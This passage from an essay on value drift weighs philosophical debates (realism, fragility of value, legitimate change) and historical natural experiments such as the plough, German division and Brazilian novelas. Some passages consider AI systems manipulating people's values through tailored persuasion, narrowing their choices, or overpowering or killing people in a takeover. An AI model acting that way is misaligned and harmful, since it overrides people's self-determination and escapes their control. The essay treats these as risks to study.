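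### The dispute over moral realism

In the exchange that produced the six steps, Dai and Christiano also argued about the choice between moral truth and reflective endorsement. Christiano said he would normally describe the problem by saying that society's values will evolve and people have preferences about how. Dai objected that this assumes *anti-realism*, the view that no moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or thinks. *Moral realism* is the view that some are. Dai said mathematicians would not describe their work as having preferences about how their beliefs evolve, because they want true beliefs and their preferences about method are guesses about how to get them.

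He thought the wording understated the problem in two ways. It made the AI's task sound easier, because an AI could follow its user's preferences about how their own values should change without having to help them find out whether those preferences were mistaken. It also made failure sound milder, because if there are only preferences, a future optimised for the wrong values is still optimised for values that somebody holds. But if people have true values and the future is optimised for something else, nearly everything may be lost.

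Christiano did not think anti-realism made anything easier. A person can have preferences about what their robot does and still be wrong about what it should do next, because the right answer depends on facts they do not know. Preferences about how one's values change can be just as complicated and easy to get wrong, and might even include a preference that those values converge on the moral truth. If anything, Christiano found the realist version easier, since people could check their values against a moral truth that exists independently of them. He asked Dai for a statement that could be wrong under realism and had no exact counterpart under anti-realism.

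Dai imagined a user who tells his AI that he wants to discover his true values by a certain method and asks for help. Dai said that if anti-realism is correct, the AI can only check whether the user really wants to use that method, but if realism is correct, it can also judge whether the method leads to the truth, and warn him or refuse if it does not. Christiano answered that he had never meant "wants" so narrowly. In his view, an assistant who fails to mention something that would completely change your mind has not helped you get what you want, even in the ordinary English sense of the phrase. He distinguished what is good in the realist's sense, what a user wants in some idealised sense, and what the user happens to want now, and thought the first two were close for practical purposes.

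His reply answers the example, because under either view a good AI warns the user that his method is likely to trap him. But the reply depends on what "idealised" means, and Christiano admitted that the ideal was hard to define. The two views still differ when people disagree. If two people reflect well but reach opposite conclusions, at least one of them has made a mistake if realism is true, whereas if it is false, both may have reasoned perfectly and each may see the other's ideal future as a waste. In that case, "society's values" on reflection might be many sets of values, and the same drift could be a loss by some of them and a gain by others.

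### Ends and means

Some apparent changes in values are only changes in what people think will work. A family that has fewer children after infant mortality falls may still want the same thing as before, for some children to grow up. If so, its values have not drifted by the definition used here. If most historical change is of this kind, human values are steadier than they look, and variant (a) of Step 1 is weaker.

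Katja Grace, an AI researcher, took roughly this position in her conversation with Hanson. She thought people's methods had changed a lot while core values, such as enjoying one's experiences, had changed much less. She would not mind coming to like different foods, as long as she still liked what she ate. Hanson replied that the ancients cared little about happiness by modern standards. He also thought, and Grace agreed, that people do not know which of their wants are basic, such as whether they want profit in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to profit.

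Hanson then showed that whether a change counts as a loss depends heavily on how the value is described. In Lantz's paraphrase, a listener might accept losing a song if people still enjoy hip hop, losing hip hop if they still enjoy music, and losing music if they still enjoy something difficult and expressive that resembles it. Hanson knew of no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace thought the answer was to preserve whatever you do value, but that only helps people who know what they value. People will find almost no change since Plato or drift within a decade, depending on whether they describe values very abstractly or in detail.

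A commenter on Nora Ammann's work, discussed below, held, like Dearnaley's critic, that only means should change, but he conceded that real people are too incoherent to have fixed ends or to tell them apart from means. That concession removes most of the view's practical use. A means can also turn into an end. Someone who saves money for her children for thirty years may keep saving after the children are rich, perhaps because she now values thrift for its own sake. A researcher trying to measure the loss in Step 2 would have to decide when thrift became an end for her.

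### Ancestors who let values change

Under variant (c) of Step 1, ordinary drift is excused because we benefited from it. Hanson argues the same way. He told Grace that any descendants may forget what matters to us, and that our ancestors took that risk by allowing us to exist. He thought it unfair to deny our descendants the choice. If the engineers of 1960 had fixed what every later computer could be like, they would have done badly. Twenty years of thinking beforehand would have taught them little, because people learn about many things only by doing them.

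Hanson said that our ancestors didn't know how strange things would get and did not coordinate to stop it. They did not choose to tolerate changes in values, so we have no bargain with them to honour. This weakens the argument that we should accept our descendants' values because our ancestors accepted ours. The argument can only be about which policy we would want every generation to follow.

Gratitude for past changes in values need not favour tolerance of future ones, as a simple model shows. Suppose each generation sees its neighbours' values as worth 90% of its own, and the shares multiply across generations. If people ten generations ago had frozen their values, then by our standard every generation since would have been worth 35% of what it could be. If everybody tolerates change, our generation is worth 100%, the next 90%, then 81%, and the total never exceeds ten full generations.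 Counting from our generation, the frozen world passes that total in the twenty-ninth generation, after about seven hundred years. By our own values, we should then wish that our ancestors had been less tolerant. The result reverses if drift is limited, for instance if later values are always worth at least half of ours. Gratitude therefore supports tolerance mainly when drift has limits, and Hanson denies that it does.

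Even if the excuse works for ordinary drift, whether it extends to AI depends on how we describe the policy. Accepting whatever our successors turn into would include AI-driven change, but accepting the changes that human children make as they grow up among other humans would include only the kind of change that produced us, and not change by tireless, personalised persuasion. The argument is compatible with either description, but the narrower one has better support because we know how that kind of change turned out. Speed also matters, because a tolerant parent lets her children grow up with different values, but if several generations' worth of change happens in fifteen years, her own values change too, and the bargain between generations doesn't require her to accept that.

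Aaronson thought people could accept a change of about 1% per generation, even if it eventually led somewhere very different. He thought they couldn't accept a sudden takeover, partly because they would have less chance to influence what replaced them. He shares almost no interests with himself at age two, but still identifies with that child through all the selves in between. Hanson replied that AI would also change continuously, since each version would resemble the one before. But small steps only reassure people if they can object along the way, and they have less time to object when the steps come faster.

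C. S. Lewis gave the opposite warning in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that humanity's so-called power over nature is in practice the power of some people over others, including people not yet born. Every generation shapes its successors through education and through what it chooses to leave them, but the successors normally rebel, which limits what their elders can do. Lewis imagined a generation so skilled at breeding and education that it could make its descendants whatever it pleased. All later generations would be weaker than that one, whatever machines they inherited. The people in charge, whom he called the Conditioners, would have put themselves above traditional morality to redesign it, so they would have only their own impulses to guide them.

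Someone who understood how to prevent drift would know most of what the Conditioners need to know. That knowledge is therefore dangerous in itself, and its harms should be weighed against the losses it prevents. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example of such a comparison. A world government would remove a 1% risk that terrorists kill everyone this century, but its controls would make all later civilisation 5% less valuable. Expected value would fall from 99% to 95% of what it would be with neither the risk nor the controls, so the safer choice is worse. An authority set up to stop drift would likewise have to prevent more loss than its controls caused to be worthwhile.

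### Legitimate and illegitimate change

If both drift and its prevention can do harm, it may be better to judge how values change than where they end up. Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, takes this approach and argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by self-determination, meaning how far a person shapes her own life and can revise her aims. For example, a woman who doesn't yet appreciate opera might take a course because she hopes to grow to love it. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration, and Ammann uses it as her model of legitimate change. If a recommendation system instead narrowed the woman's tastes because predictable users are easier to serve, the change would be illegitimate, even if she enjoyed herself just as much.

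Ammann has to show that preventing a legitimate change in values is harmful, since a person who never discovers opera doesn't miss it. She argues that a society that stopped people from pursuing such changes would be authoritarian, and that people wouldn't choose such a society if they didn't know what their place in it would be. She also borrows John Stuart Mill's point that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds.

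Ammann's main example of how AI might prevent legitimate change is *value collapse*, an idea she takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. People's values affect what they notice. When a school adopts grade averages as its measure of success, teachers and students start to notice whatever affects the average. Curiosity and good judgement affect it less, so people pay less attention to those qualities and are less likely to notice that the measure leaves them out. This makes the measure harder to replace. Ammann doesn't think this always happens, and she accepts that measures are useful for comparing unlike things.

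She expects AI to make it worse. A human who reads job applications may come across an odd candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong sort of person. An AI that applies the firm's criteria will be better than the human at finding people who meet them and at ignoring everyone else, so the firm never learns that its criteria are wrong. An assistant that suggests hobbies based on what a man already likes could have the same effect on him. In these cases people's values stay the same, but they lose the ability to find out that those values should change.

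In principle, this standard avoids the trouble with Plato's ten years, because it requires knowing only whether he could argue, refuse and leave, not which values are correct. In practice the line is blurred, because children acquire nearly all their first values under pressure from parents and schools, and few people call that illegitimate. The standard also doesn't measure how large a loss is. Every step of the random walk that Dearnaley fears might pass Ammann's test, however bad its end looked to the people who began it.

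### How fast worth falls with distance

The size of the loss depends on how quickly worth falls as values move away from the standard. A shift of three equal steps leaves 91% of the original worth if each step removes 3% of what remains, but less than 3% if each step removes 70%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI alignment, argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He calls this the fragility of value. A civilisation without boredom might find its single best experience and repeat it for ever, and one without consciousness might make wonderful discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that several different single changes would each be ruinous, not that every possible change would be.

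John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, sketched a way to picture this. Near the best possible world, some changes matter a great deal and others hardly at all. Let *x* measure a change in how much ceremony people want at funerals, and *y* a change in how much they care whether strangers suffer. Suppose

share of worth lost = 0.01x² + 0.9y²

A one-unit move in *x* causes a 1% loss, and a one-unit move in *y* causes a 90% loss. Splitting the same one-unit move equally between the two directions causes a loss of about 45%, close to Christiano's guess. These numbers are invented, but they show why nobody can derive a loss from a measured distance alone. If a survey finds that values are changing quickly, estimating the loss also requires knowing which values changed.

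Grace doubted that value is as fragile as Yudkowsky's cases suggest. She argued that his examples leave out something enormous, as people sometimes do when they list what matters. Someone listing the features of a face might omit nostrils, but a machine-learning system that has seen many faces makes much smaller errors. She also thought that a slightly wrong future might still strike us as a wondrous utopia, though not the best one possible. If AI did not take over suddenly, the important question would be how fast people could correct it compared with how fast its influence grew. Dai, commenting on her post, was not fully convinced by the fragility argument either. He worried more that people do not know what their values are, especially in unfamiliar situations, so neither designers nor AI systems can simply read them off.

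Another objection is that some values are less accidental than they appear. Boredom drives people to explore, which is useful to almost any agent in an unfamiliar world. Hanson similarly expects laughter, love and law to survive in some form because they serve a function. People who worry about losing them often reply that they want the human versions. This is again a dispute about how abstractly people hold their values, as in Hanson's ladder from song to music.

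Carlsmith examines the best general argument for fragility. Two sets of values may agree about all the choices people normally face, because people formed both by thinking about those choices. But when somebody with enormous power pursues one set as far as possible, they reach strange possibilities where the two sets disagree. For example, two people may both oppose theft and support charity, but if each could arrange the whole universe, one might fill it with pleasure and the other with hymns.

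Carlsmith notices that nothing in this argument restricts it to AI. Some of his own friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky counts as a disaster. If small differences in values are enough to make a future worthless, most people would find one another's ideal futures worthless. A person's future self would be a threat too, since reading a book or falling in love might slightly change her values. Carlsmith takes this conclusion as a reason to doubt or complicate the premises rather than accept it. He also points out that people with different values live together tolerably because none of them has absolute power. He adds that a balance of power is not enough, because good values still need enough power behind them to protect them.

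If values were extremely fragile, ordinary drift would cause most of the damage even without AI, which is the same problem that a very high loss per generation poses for Step 2. But the harm from a given amount of drift also depends on how much power people have. Caring slightly less about beauty would make a village's houses slightly uglier, but might make a vast difference in a civilisation that can rebuild planets. In a later essay, Carlsmith suggests that some extremity of this kind is important to the case for fragility, and asks whether powerful agents might choose not to push their values so far. AI could therefore make a given amount of drift more harmful even if it did not speed drift up.

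There may also be a limit to how good a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world of a hundred billion free and happy people, without war and with very little suffering. By common sense, that world is a good part of the way to the best possible future. If the limit is low, many different sets of values could produce a future close to it, and drift would do little harm as long as people went on flourishing. The paper argues that this view is not well enough supported to rely on, but it also rejects the idea that nearly all futures are either excellent or worthless. Future resources may be split among groups with different aims, which would leave some value even if most of the groups had drifted badly. Partial losses like the one in Step 2 are therefore plausible, and worth preventing even when no single event looks like a catastrophe.

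### The case for letting values drift

Gordon Worley, another writer on AI alignment, thinks value drift is mostly good. He sees a "value" as just a name for a pattern in how someone repeatedly judges things. New conditions and evidence lead to new judgements, and the pattern changes. He suspects that people want to stop this because they are attached to their present values and fear change. His example is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good using evidence. He asks members who worry about losing their commitment to imagine racists looking for ways to keep one another racist whatever they learn. Most people would find that disturbing, and Worley sees no reason to judge a movement differently because they like it.

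The example works because racists have something wrong to unlearn, so it relies on a standard that Worley claims not to need. A critic objected more broadly that every value has causes that might have gone another way. If that were a reason to let a value go, it would be a reason to let all of them go, including the objection to cruelty. The critic compared himself to the winner of a race, who doesn't agonise over the worlds in which someone else won. Others thought Worley had failed to distinguish being persuaded by a good argument, which brings a person closer to what she would endorse on reflection, from having her brain rewired by a cosmic ray, which may not. Worley replied that idealised values are even more obscure than ordinary ones.

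Hanson's defence relies less on a theory of what values are. He fears that a civilisation frightened of strange descendants will set up global controls, stay in one solar system and slowly decay. He would rather fill a million galaxies with descendants whose values he would find very weird. He also discounts his concern by the amount of change, which makes their strangeness easier to accept.

Mowshowitz asked Hanson what would make him wish that nobody had built AI. Hanson found such judgements hard, but in Lantz's account he said a future that was uniform all the way to the horizon would disappoint him, because the universe already looks like that and he hopes for something more complex. So even Hanson has a standard by which drift could go wrong, though a much looser one than Yudkowsky's. Lantz adds that there may be conditions a civilisation can drift into but never leave. A defender of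 drift has good reason to fear those conditions, because they would end the freedom to change that he defends.

### Misaligned AI as a case of drift

Hanson extends his tolerance to AI systems, which he regards as descendants that will inherit many human concerns and quarrels. He thinks people demand a loyalty from AI that they would never demand from their grandchildren. Mowshowitz agrees that he himself demands more of AI, and thinks he is right to do so.

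A participant in an online discussion drew a different conclusion from the same comparison. He argued that fear of misaligned AI is already a fear of value drift, because people fear that the next holders of power will not share our values. He added that aligning the first generation of very capable AI systems would not guarantee that later generations stayed aligned, and that if extreme drift is likely anyway, preventing the first failure achieves less than people think. An opponent compared this to telling a ten-year-old not to bother avoiding a car because she will be a different person in twenty years. He replied that a ninety-year-old, who has much less to lose, was the right comparison.

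Another participant objected to treating cultural change and extermination as the same kind of event. They can look alike if judged only by which values end up in control, but they happen in very different ways. People who slowly change their minds can argue and turn back, while people whom an AI has killed or overpowered have not changed their minds at all. The comparison does show that alignment and drift are linked. The more of the future's value later drift would destroy, the less there is to gain from aligning the first AI systems, unless the people who align them also use the time this gives them to learn how values change.

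## What history shows about values and circumstances

Step 1 starts from the claim that human values may be very sensitive to people's circumstances. Most historical changes in circumstances are poor tests of this claim, because values can change circumstances too. If women stay at home in a society that ploughs its fields, ploughing may have kept them there, or people who already wanted women at home may have adopted the plough. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to people's values, such as a border drawn by foreign armies, changes life for some people but not for others like them.

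### How a society gets its energy

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that people's values depend on how their society obtains energy. Most people today think democracy and gender equality are good and violence and inequality of wealth are bad. Morris says most people who lived in the 10,000 years before the nineteenth century thought the opposite. Foragers, who hunt and gather, tend to value equality and accept a good deal of violence. Farmers accept hierarchy but tolerate less violence. People in societies that burn fossil fuels have swung back towards equality and turned even further against violence.

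Morris argues that values change through selection. Each source of energy, in his account, strictly limits which kinds of society can succeed, and each kind of society rewards particular values. In forager bands, according to the announcement of his lecture at the Commonwealth Club (2015), people who value equality but are ready to settle problems violently do better. Farming rewards different values. Suppose the people of one valley will take orders from a chief and those of the next will not. The first group can dig a long canal, feed more children and eventually crowd out the second, although nobody adopted hierarchy for that reason.

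This account leaves room for reformers, whose principled arguments against slavery and for the equality of women helped to change minds. But similar arguments had failed for centuries, and they began to win widely at about the time that industry arrived. If Morris is right, values have followed circumstances since farming began, as Step 1 requires. Because people are again changing how they capture energy, he expects that today's most cherished values will probably stop being useful fairly soon. In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, he described the way people live in this century as probably a short-lived aberration.

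The book includes replies from four critics. The classicist Richard Seaford objected that Morris assumes competition and the pursuit of efficiency drive all cultural change. Seaford thought this made the ideology of late capitalism look like a law of nature, a charge Morris dismissed, according to *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (Pitetti, 2017). The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished the values a society happens to hold from those that are actually right. She also doubted that people could keep holding a value if they thought its only purpose was to help their society succeed. The historian Jonathan Spence worried that such broad categories lose what life in any real society was like. The novelist Margaret Atwood considered what would happen to modern values if the energy ran out.

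Korsgaard's distinction limits what Morris can show about the loss of values. A peasant's belief in his lord's right to rule may have suited farming and still have been mistaken, in which case losing it was an improvement. Morris also sums up his view as "each age gets the thought it needs", to which a reviewer of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* in The Humanist responded, "Tautology alert!" The claim is circular if the only evidence that an age needed a thought is that people had it. Morris avoids this problem when he says in advance which values each energy source should favour, but he has only three kinds of society to compare, and exceptions are easy to find. Classical Athens, for example, was a farming society whose male citizens governed themselves as equals, though they also kept slaves. His thesis is a plausible account of the general direction of change, but it needs support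 from cases where researchers can isolate the cause.

### Centuries: the plough

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that old farming methods explain some of today's differences in gender roles. Hoes and digging sticks suit both sexes fairly well. A plough takes upper-body strength and bursts of power to pull it or control the animal pulling it. Ploughing also reduces the need for weeding, which women and children often did, and is hard to combine with minding small children. So where people ploughed, men tended to work in the fields and women in the house, and people came to see this arrangement as natural.

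In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested the idea by linking old records to modern surveys. They used an atlas of pre-industrial societies to find which of 1,265 ethnic groups had used the plough, and matched those groups to 7,612 languages spoken today. They then used a map of where each language is spoken to estimate the share of each country's people whose ancestors used the plough.

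"On the Origins of Gender Roles: Women and the Plough" compared countries with similar incomes, climates and early political development. In countries where everyone's ancestors had used the plough, the share of women in the labour force was about 12 percentage points lower than in countries where no one's ancestors had. The average was 51%. The share of firms with a female owner was 15 points lower, and women's share of seats in parliament was 5 points lower. People in districts where ancestors had used the plough were also more likely than others in the same country to agree that men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, although that result is only weakly significant.

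Unequal societies may have been more likely to adopt the plough, so Alesina and colleagues used differences in soil and climate to isolate the plough's effect. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, because farmers must prepare a lot of land quickly to grow them. A society's views about women don't affect which crops its land suits, so crop suitability works roughly like a lottery that handed out ploughs. When Alesina and colleagues used only the variation in plough use predicted by crop suitability, the estimated effect on women's work rose to about 22 points. They think the simple comparison understates the effect because more advanced societies were more likely to adopt the plough and are richer today. The method assumes that land suited to wheat did not affect gender roles in some other way. They controlled for slope, soil depth, temperature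 and rainfall, but acknowledged that they could not take this assumption for granted.

The effects of old farming methods might persist through laws and industries rather than through people's values. Alesina and colleagues therefore studied daughters of immigrants to the United States, who grew up with American laws and employers however their ancestors farmed. Those whose parents came from plough-using countries were still 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Comparing this with the 12-point gap between countries, the economists suggested that values and beliefs passed down in families account for roughly 35–50% of the effect. The children of immigrants are not a random sample, though, and some live in neighbourhoods that recreate the customs of their parents' country.

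This evidence has limits. The plough accounts for only about 6% of the variation between countries in the share of women who work. Its effect on women's work disappears when districts within the same country are compared, although it reappears in census data that record each woman's own ethnic group. Neighbouring countries also resemble one another for many reasons, so 165 countries provide fewer than 165 independent tests. Finally, Alesina and colleagues treat the beliefs they measure as rules of thumb, which people follow to avoid working out every decision from scratch. A rule of thumb about who should work is at least partly a means to other ends, so some of what lasted may not be a value in the sense that matters for drift.

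Many families stopped ploughing only a few generations ago, and until then the norm's original cause was still operating. The study therefore shows that a norm can outlive its cause by a few generations, but it doesn't show that a norm can do so for a thousand years.

### One generation: the German border

The Allies divided Germany in 1945, and until 1990 East Germans lived under a communist government that redistributed heavily and intervened in most of economic life. Armies and diplomats drew the border between the two states without regard to which Germans liked socialism. Reunification put both halves under the same laws, and researchers could then study how 45 years of different government had affected people's views.

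Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, found that East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did. In the 2005 version of the paper, the gap remained after they controlled for economic incentives, so it does not seem to be explained only by East Germans being poorer and having more to gain from redistribution. The gap was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest, as one would expect if experience of the system had shaped their views. One possible cause, mentioned in the NBER's summary of the research, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, is that schools taught the virtues of communism.

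Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln also found that East and West Germans were growing more alike, and calculated that the difference between them would disappear in one to two generations. That estimate now looks optimistic, because twenty-seven years after reunification East Germans still favoured redistribution more strongly and convergence had slowed. Even people born after 1990 differed according to where their families came from, so East German parents had evidently passed on preferences they formed before reunification.

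When a gap closes more slowly as it shrinks, a forecast based on its early pace is misleading. Suppose a gap closes by 30% in its first decade. If it kept shrinking by the same amount each decade, it would be gone in about 33 years. If each decade instead removed 30% of what remained, more than a third of the gap would be left after 30 years.

The border was also an imperfect experiment. Roughly three million people left East Germany before its government sealed the border in 1961, and those who disliked communism had the most reason to go, so some of the gap may reflect who stayed. The two regions also differed before the war. What people want from the state depends partly on whether they think the poor are unlucky or lazy, which is a factual belief rather than a value. Still, the case suggests that a government can shift political preferences within about two generations, and that the shift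 takes at least as long to fade.

### A few years: soap operas and textbooks

Brazilian women had an average of 6.3 children in 1960 and 2.3 in 2000. The government had no policy of limiting births, and for a time it was illegal to advertise contraceptives. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) asked in *Soap Operas and Fertility* whether television had contributed to the decline. The share of households with a television grew from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991, and tens of millions of people watched the Globo network's evening soap operas, or *novelas*. The families on screen were much smaller than real ones. In 115 Globo novelas from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and 21% had one.

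Globo's signal reached different places in different years, partly because governments handed out broadcasting licences as political favours. La Ferrara and colleagues could therefore compare births in the same area before and after the signal arrived, across 3,475 areas. They found that fertility declined only after Globo arrived. In the 2012 version of the study, quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), coverage reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average. That is about the same as the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling, and it accounts for about 7% of the overall fall in fertility.

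Several details suggest that the stories had an effect beyond that of television itself. Parents in areas with the signal more often named children after characters in that year's novelas. A rival network that showed mostly imported programmes, which Brazilians did not see as realistic portrayals of their society, had no significant effect on births. Women responded most when they were close in age to the heroines, and births fell more in years just after novelas about people rising in society. The effect was strongest among poorer and less educated women. It was absent in women under 25 and largest in those aged 35 to 44, so viewers mostly stopped having children sooner rather than starting later.

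Some of the influence was deliberate. Several writers in trouble with the military government took jobs at Globo and used the plots of their soap operas to spread ideas such as women's emancipation and criticism of traditional religion. This resembles the manipulation that Dai fears, except that many people today would applaud it.

La Ferrara and colleagues could not observe values directly, because the census did not ask about attitudes. A woman who stops at two children after watching novelas may want a large family less than before, or she may want the same things but have learned that small families are possible and respectable. They mention two related studies with different results. When cable television reached villages in India, women reported greater autonomy and less tolerance of domestic violence, which looks more like a change in values. In Rwanda, Elizabeth Paluck found that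 a radio soap opera about reconciliation changed what listeners thought others considered acceptable, but did little to change their own beliefs.

Schoolbooks can also change political views quickly. Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government introduced a new high-school curriculum province by province, having stated in advance which political views it wanted students to adopt. *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), by Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, surveyed about two thousand students at Peking University and compared those who had just missed the new textbooks with those just young enough to have used them. Students taught from the new books thought better of China's government and were more sceptical of free markets, and their views about democracy also moved in the direction the government wanted. The evidence on whether their behaviour changed was mixed. The students all attended one elite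 university, some may have given answers they thought were expected, and nobody knows whether the effect will last into middle age.

Gender norms can survive for generations even though a few years of television can change how many children people have, because differences between groups can last while all the groups change. Alesina and colleagues cite figures for American women aged 35 to 44, whose participation in the labour force rose from 25% to 46% between 1950 and 1970. That change over twenty years is bigger than the 12-point difference they attribute to the plough. Daughters of different immigrant groups can likewise keep their relative positions while all of them move. Studies of persistence measure those relative positions, so a finding that old differences persist gives little reassurance about how far everyone's values might drift together.

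### Did past change harden values?

The best historical evidence on hardening, the resistance to familiar kinds of change in variant (b), comes from research on weather. Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, who also studied the plough, asked in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021) why some peoples hold to tradition more tightly than others.

They started from models in evolutionary anthropology, and a stripped-down version shows the idea. Each generation can copy its parents or pay a cost to work out for itself what to do. Suppose that behaviour suited to current conditions is worth 1 and unsuited behaviour is worth 0, that working things out always succeeds but costs *c*, and that conditions have changed since the parents' time with probability *p*. If the parents' customs suited their own conditions,

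value of copying = 1 − p

value of working it out = 1 − c

Copying is therefore better when *p* is smaller than *c*. If the effort of learning cancels out a tenth of the benefit, tradition is worth following as long as conditions change less than once in ten generations. In fuller versions of the model, some people must keep learning, because if everyone copied, their customs would eventually suit nobody. But these versions also predict that people whose ancestors lived in stable conditions will value tradition more.

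Giuliano and Nunn tested this using reconstructions of the climate from the year 500 to 1900. They divided those centuries into 20-year generations and measured how much the average climate differed from one generation to the next in the places where each population's ancestors lived. As predicted, people whose ancestors lived with more climate variation attach less importance to tradition today, and their customs have persisted less. Among the descendants of immigrants to the United States, for instance, those whose ancestors came from places with more variable climates were more likely to marry outside their group and less likely to speak their ancestral language at home. Comparing people within one country helps rule out present laws and economies as the explanation, but people whose ancestors lived in different climates may also differ for other reasons.

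This finding gives mixed support to the idea of hardening. It supports the idea that people's openness to change was adjusted to past conditions, so they may be poorly adjusted to a very different rate of change. A population that learned to trust tradition because conditions changed once in twenty generations will keep trusting it for a while if conditions begin to change every ten years. But if hardening means that living through many upheavals makes people harder to move, the finding is evidence against it. The populations that had experienced the most change became the most willing to give up their customs, and seem to have learned when to change.

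The two ideas can be reconciled if people became flexible about means to protect their ends. A herding family that gives up its traditional route after three dry years may do so because it cares as much as ever about keeping its children alive. Giuliano and Nunn measured attachment to tradition in general, so their results can't show whether the underlying values grew stronger, grew weaker or stayed the same.

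We can also learn little from Giuliano and Nunn's evidence about changes with no precedent. They compared populations that had all faced the same broad kind of challenge to different degrees, whereas variant (b) predicts what happens when the kind of challenge changes. When the climate shifts, people who abandon a custom can soon tell from the harvest whether the new one works. If a patient and skilful persuader talks someone into a new view of friendship, that person has no comparable way to check it. Someone who is quick to drop old customs might therefore cope better than a traditionalist with a new climate but worse with a new kind of persuasion.

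### Technology first, values second

Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, accepts that people's values have changed a great deal, but doubts that these changes did much to shape history. The move from foraging to farming brought kings, slavery, new religions and more disease. He thinks this happened because technology and economic pressure changed, not because foragers had first become less egalitarian, keener on slavery or fonder of living in one place. He sees the changes in values as, to a significant degree, a result of those technological and economic changes.

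The average human society in 1000 AD was very different from the average one in 10,000 BC. He guesses that the difference would have been less than half as large without any technological or economic change. Available technology affects which kinds of society appear and last, and over long periods this effect outweighs other pressures.

Another participant in the discussion replied with the example of vegetarianism, which has been much more common in India than in China for centuries. India and southern China have fairly similar climates and crops, so technology does not obviously explain the difference. The difference matters because factory farming is plausibly one of the larger sources of suffering that people cause today. Garfinkel called this a good example and added that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years. He agreed that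 such semi-random cultural differences can be important and lasting, but maintained that technology matters more over very long periods.

The example shows that economic competition leaves some values unchanged. Two societies can both farm rice successfully while disagreeing about whether animals' lives matter, and a difference that does not affect who wins can last as long as people pass it on. Drift may matter most for such differences, because chance and persuasion have more influence over them. If competition strongly favoured one view of animals, it would push everybody towards that view whatever they thought.

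Garfinkel's argument is consistent with Step 1. If farming turned egalitarian foragers into subjects of kings, values are sensitive to circumstances. The argument challenges Step 4 more, because people may understand drift well and still be unable to prevent it. A forager band that foresaw what farming would do to its descendants' values could have refused to farm, but its neighbours might have farmed anyway, multiplied and taken its land. Understanding would not have helped the band without some way to escape the competition.

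His argument might also apply less well in future. Garfinkel suggested that random drift could become more important if selection becomes much weaker, and Hanson thinks selection has already weakened that much. The person Garfinkel was debating thought that values would matter more from now on because people are gaining the power to shape their surroundings as they wish, and so will be limited mainly by what they want.

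Competition may also stay strong but begin to favour different values. In Morris's account, farming and industry both rewarded values that helped large numbers of people work together. Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI systems that pass on culture without people. If such systems also took over most work, a society might no longer need healthy, educated and cooperative people to prosper. By Morris's and Garfinkel's reasoning, its values would eventually change to suit these conditions. Garfinkel thinks the AI revolution could turn out much worse by present values than farming did by the values of foragers, partly because human biology strongly favours certain values and AI systems need not share that bias.

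### Which variant the record supports

The historical record best supports variant (a), which holds that ordinary change has already moved values a long way and AI need only speed it up. Morris's broad history and the cases of the plough, the German border and Brazilian television all suggest that people come to want different things when their lives change, sometimes within a few years. None of these changes required a new kind of influence that people had no defence against.

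But variant (a) also says that this past variation was bad, and the record on that is mixed. By the values most people hold today, the shift towards hierarchy under farming was a loss and the later shift towards equality was a gain. Natural experiments can show that values changed and how quickly, but not whether the change was good. They also covered only women's work, the role of the state, family size and political opinion. No one found that a border or a television network had stopped parents loving their children or made people indifferent to pain. These figures don't come close to establishing that one generation of change could destroy half of what is valuable.

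Variant (b) has weaker support. Giuliano and Nunn give reason to think that people's openness to change was adapted to past conditions, but no case here shows values changing suddenly because an influence was new. Television was still new in Brazilian homes in 1970, but it explains perhaps a fourteenth of the fall in births. It also showed everyone the same story and could not respond to viewers, so its modest effect is a limited guide to the effects of AI systems that can tailor what they say to each person.

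For variant (c), history can show only that there was a lot of ordinary change to excuse. Whether people should excuse it depends on the argument about which policy every generation ought to follow.

If (a) is the best-supported version, the case for worrying about AI depends more on how much it speeds up familiar changes than on whether it is a strange new influence. A television network took about two decades to reach most of Brazil, and East Germany's government had 45 years to shape its citizens. Reformers, parents and rival governments had decades to notice these changes and argue about them.

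## What surveys show about change within lives and between generations

If the danger of AI lies mostly in speeding up familiar kinds of change, Step 2 needs an estimate of how fast those changes normally happen. Surveys are the best source because they cover far more people and opinions than natural experiments do, though they can rarely show what caused a change.

### Age, period and cohort

Suppose a survey finds that 20-year-olds care much less about religion than 70-year-olds. This could be a *cohort effect*, a lasting difference between people born at different times. The young would then keep their attitude for life, and society would become less religious as they replaced their elders. It could also be an *age effect*, meaning that people become more religious as they get older. Today's 20-year-olds would then do the same, and society would stay about as religious as it is now. A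 single survey would give the same result either way. PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age* describes a study of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75, who each filled in a questionnaire about their values between 2017 and 2023. The headline presents the differences as effects of ageing, but the older participants also grew up in another era, so some of the differences may be cohort effects.

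Researchers can do better by putting the same question to a fresh sample every few years. These *repeated cross-sections* show whether the average answer has changed. Researchers can also group people by year of birth to follow each generation as it ages. If all the generations change together, the cause may be a *period effect*, something that happens to everybody at once, such as a war or a change in the law. A *panel* surveys the same individuals repeatedly, so it can also show who changed and whether the change lasted.

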